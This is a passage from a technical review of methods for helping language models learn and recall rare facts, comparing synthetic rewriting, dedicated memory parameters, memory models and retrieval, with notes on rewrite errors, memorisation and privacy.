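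The researchers expanded 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million by rewriting them, then trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on the result. Its accuracy on four-choice questions about the texts rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% when it could search the texts, so training on the rewrites gave about 80% of the improvement that search did. Training on the original texts alone lowered the model's accuracy.

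Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model, in which accuracy after t rewrites is

accuracy(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of relations that the source states directly, and C is the additional share that can be deduced by combining stated relations. Each aₖ is the chance that one rewrite fills in a relation of type k, and μₖ is the proportion of that type. The curve fits their results well. But the model assumes that a single statement is enough to learn a relation, so it explains why new connections help but not why repetition does. It also implies that rewriting cannot supply a birthday that the source omits.

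### Active Reading

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model choose how to rewrite each document:

1. The model reads the document and lists ways to study it, such as making a timeline. In one version, the prompt mentions a trivia competition, and the model first writes questions about the document and then a study strategy for each.
2. A new prompt gives the model one strategy and the document, and the model writes the study material. This step is repeated for every strategy.
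3. The researchers train the model on all this material, mixed with some ordinary pretraining text.

One strategy might turn Wilma Tresk's obituary into a timeline that starts on 9 March 1931. Another might turn it into flashcards with the date on the front and her name on the back, which would also train the model on the fact in reverse order.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words from the relevant articles.

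| Training text | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| The articles, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading, trivia version | 66% |
| None, but with the right article in the prompt | 66% |

Active Reading produced more varied text than the other methods, and Lin and colleagues think this is why it worked better. Missing answers can't explain the gap, because in a sample of 100 questions, the other methods' rewrites also contained most of the answers.

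These roughly 6,000 articles make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia, so the model was trained on several hundred thousand words for each one. The facts had also probably appeared several times in its pretraining data. When the researchers added rewrites of 16 times as many articles, accuracy fell substantially. A higher learning rate and a larger share of ordinary text largely solved this problem.

The researchers then rewrote all of Wikipedia, producing a trillion tokens, and trained the model on 8 trillion tokens in total, half of them ordinary text. The model's score on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It still missed about three-quarters of the questions, and its score fell from 54 to 49 on a mathematics benchmark and from 48 to 39 on a programming one.

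### How much rewriting it takes

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Active Reading and EntiGraph on the stories and articles that Yang and colleagues used. With up to 700 million tokens of rewritten text, each method used alone levelled off below the accuracy of search. When they trained on an equal mixture of Active Reading documents and question-answer pairs, accuracy kept rising. It rose further when they told the rewriting model to focus on a different question each time.

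The resulting 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.2%, compared with 65.3% for the original model with search. Across two models and three collections, training beat search in five of six comparisons, and combining the two did best in all six. Question-answer pairs about unrelated medical records also helped the model use what it learned from the stories, so some of the benefit seems to come from practice at recalling facts.

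Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion parameters would need 102 times the original amount of text to match search, one with 8 billion 142 times, and one with 1.7 billion 813 times. They got these figures by extending fitted curves beyond the roughly 50-fold expansion they tested in that experiment. They put the computation for their largest run, including the rewriting, at 18.5 hours on one H100 chip running at its theoretical top speed.

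Expanding each text to 142 times its original length takes little compute for a few hundred stories, but a lot for everything a model reads once. A billion 300-token obituaries would become about 43 trillion tokens, seven times the size of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

### Errors in the rewritten text

Training on a false statement raises its probability, just as training on a true one does. An occasional error may do little harm, because if one rewrite in a hundred gives Wilma Tresk's birthday as 19 March, the other 99 still give the right date. But if the rewriting model misreads the obituary the same way every time, or the newspaper misprinted the date, rewriting turns one error into hundreds of exposures. A strategy that links the document to other knowledge can also lead the rewriting model to invent details about someone it has no other information about.

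Yang and colleagues kept the source in the prompt to reduce such errors. After training, they asked the models to summarize the articles from memory and used GPT-4 to count false claims. When they asked for more detail, the model trained on the original texts made many more false claims, while the EntiGraph model made only a few more. This is reassuring, but it is only indirect evidence that the rewrites were accurate.

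Lin and colleagues instructed the model not to add material when it paraphrased, but gave no such instruction when it applied an Active Reading strategy. They measured how varied the rewrites were and whether they contained the answers, but did not count the false statements in them. Developers could check each rewrite against its source, at extra cost.

### Separate parameters for rare knowledge

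Common text can overwrite a rare fact because both change the same parameters. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, reduced this interference by giving different topics their own parameters. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by content into 16 groups, split each group into 16, and repeated the split twice more.

Each group has its own blocks of parameters. When a program processes a document from a group, it attaches that group's blocks to a shared "anchor" model, and training updates only the anchor and the attached blocks. On average, a block for one of the 4,096 third-level groups is active for one document in 4,096, and those documents cover related topics. When a user asks a question, the program chooses blocks by comparing the question with the groups.

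The researchers tested whether models knew the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the fifth of elements that appear least often in the training data, a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 17% without the attached blocks and 83% with them. The blocks added only about 10% to the model's size.

On a set of knowledge benchmarks, blocks matched to the question raised a 160-million-parameter model's average score from 34.1% to 40.3%. A single general-purpose block of the same size raised it to only 35.7%, so most of the gain came from the matching.

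The full collections of blocks held 4.6 to 21.1 billion parameters, and the models that used them trained on another 1.1 trillion tokens. The largest model took only about 5% longer to produce a 40-token answer, since most blocks stay in storage.

Even the rarest elements appear in many documents, so the test doesn't show what happens to a fact seen only once. Each third-level group, the finest used in these models, covers about 780,000 documents on average. Wilma Tresk's obituary would probably share a block with many other obituaries, which are the texts most likely to replace her birthday with someone else's.

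The same limit applies to removing facts. Blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the memory cut a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. Developers might be able to restrict a whole topic this way, but deleting a block to remove one person's birthday would also remove knowledge learned from many other documents.

### A memory model that reproduces more training text

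Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, put the extra memory in a second language model, which runs alongside an unchanged base model. To prepare its training data, a program takes each position in a corpus and finds other positions where the preceding text is similar. It records which tokens came next, giving closer matches more weight. The memory model learns to reproduce these probabilities and also to predict the actual next token. When the models generate text, the program combines their predictions:

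p(next token) = (1 − α) × p_base + α × p_memory

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the memory counts. No search is needed at this stage.

Adding a 6.9-billion-parameter memory to a 410-million-parameter base model raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.9 to 37.3, about the same as a single 12-billion-parameter model. Gains on little-known subjects were smaller. PopQA scores rose by only 1.1 to 1.4 points when the memory was the same size as the base model. The method also takes a lot of computation to prepare, because it involves searching a corpus of 207 billion tokens for matches to every position.

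The method may work poorly for facts that appear only once in training. The program discards a position's match with itself, so if only one text gives Wilma Tresk's birthday, the closest matches will probably be other people's obituaries, with other dates. Then only the ordinary next-token part of the training makes the correct date, 9 March, more likely.

The researchers also tested whether this kind of training makes a model reproduce more of its training text. They compared a memory model with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same biology data with the same amount of compute.

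| Text to reproduce exactly | Ordinary model | Memory model |
|---|---|---|
| The next 16 tokens of an answer about an enzyme | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| A hidden four-word phrase in an answer about DNA | 22.6% | 56.5% |

The training method therefore increased exact reproduction. But the answers use stock phrases such as "identifies the enzyme's function", and the researchers didn't test similar unseen text, so the models may have predicted some answers without memorising them.

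Only 30 of the 1,024 enzyme continuations occurred in exactly one training record. The ordinary model reproduced 6 of these and the memory model 11. The memory model reproduced 8 that the ordinary model missed, and the ordinary model reproduced 3 that the memory model missed. This difference could easily be due to chance.

### Searching for the fact instead

Retrieval-augmented generation keeps facts in documents. A program searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. One copy of an obituary is enough, because the model doesn't have to retain the fact through later training. The model can use the same passage whether the question gives the person's name and asks for the date or gives the date and asks for the name.

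The system that Kusuma and colleagues built to search a model's own pretraining data can also abstain. It finds the ten passages most similar to the question, and a version of the model trained for this task checks whether each contains enough information to answer the question. If none does, the system outputs "I don't know". Otherwise, another trained version answers from the first suitable passage.

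The system got 62.8% of its answers right, and it correctly answered 54.9% of the questions that the training data could answer. These figures combine into a score of 58.6, compared with 40.1 for the best method without search. Giving the system a passage known to contain the answer raised the score to 68.3, so better search would help but wouldn't remove all the errors.

Without the relevance check, the version trained to answer from passages scored 19.7, below the 30.8 that the original model scored without search. The trained version had been given only relevant passages in training, so it had no practice with irrelevant ones.

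Preparing the 207 billion tokens for this kind of search took 240 hours on three A100 chips. At the same rate, preparing Olmo 3's pretraining data would take more than nine months on those three chips, though the work is easy to divide among more chips.

### Why search misses rare names

Many search systems use an embedding model to turn questions and passages into lists of numbers, then return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The embedding model also learns from text, so it can handle names poorly if they were rare in that text. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a question about the birthplace of Pope John XIX returned a page about John X of Antioch. Keyword search is less prone to this mistake because it matches the words themselves and gives more weight to unusual ones.

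The researchers trained a better embedding model on questions about little-read Wikipedia subjects. They kept only questions that another model could reconstruct from their embeddings (lists of numbers), because they expected these to be easier to learn from. They also tried choosing between this model and keyword search for each question. The table shows how often the first ten passages retrieved contained the answer to a PopQA question.

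| Search method | Rare subjects | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Best existing embedding model | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 81.3% |
| RPDR or keyword search, chosen by question | 79.1% | 81.3% |

Training on randomly chosen questions about rare subjects gave 66.8% for those subjects, so the selection helped. Of 50 remaining failures reviewed, 72% involved names with unusual spellings or characters, and 24% involved ambiguous questions. The rare subjects had frequencies between 10 and 100, so a person mentioned once could be even harder to find.

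Finding a passage also doesn't guarantee a right answer. With RPDR, GPT-3.5 answered 41.4% of the questions about rare subjects correctly, up from 22.7% without search. For common subjects, keyword search lowered its accuracy from 50.3% to 42.6%, probably because irrelevant passages kept it from giving answers it could have recalled.

### What search cannot supply

Search can't find a fact that no document in the collection states. If Wilma Tresk's newspaper closed its website and nobody kept a copy, even a perfect search would find nothing. Search also returns a misprinted date as readily as a correct one, and if another woman has the same name, it may find the wrong obituary.

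A search can miss the answer when the question doesn't contain the right words. If a doctor describes a patient's symptoms without knowing the name of the rare disease that explains them, a search could miss the only relevant case report. Lin and colleagues argue that knowledge stored in parameters could help with such questions, because the model can connect facts without searching for each one. Search also takes time and makes prompts longer.

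### Choosing which facts to strengthen

A method that helps a model recall who wrote an obscure paper can also help it recall a private person's address. Frequency doesn't distinguish these facts, because both may appear only once in the training data. The trivia version of Active Reading prompts the model to cover "every piece of information" in a document, which for an obituary would include the names of living relatives.

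Rewriting can also weaken other protections, because differential privacy that protects one sequence does little for a fact restated in a hundred sequences. Selective duplication has the same problem, since copying a document reinforces all its details.

Developers can start by choosing suitable sources, such as library catalogues, but many documents mix public and private facts. A paper's first page, for example, may give its authors' names and personal email addresses. Rewriting allows finer control than copying because developers can include questions about who wrote the paper and leave out questions about the authors' contact details. The original page may still expose the model to the email addresses, so developers would also need to remove them before training.

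With search, developers can limit who sees a document or delete it from the collection. This is much easier than removing a fact from a model's parameters, but it doesn't affect what the model already learned from the document in training.
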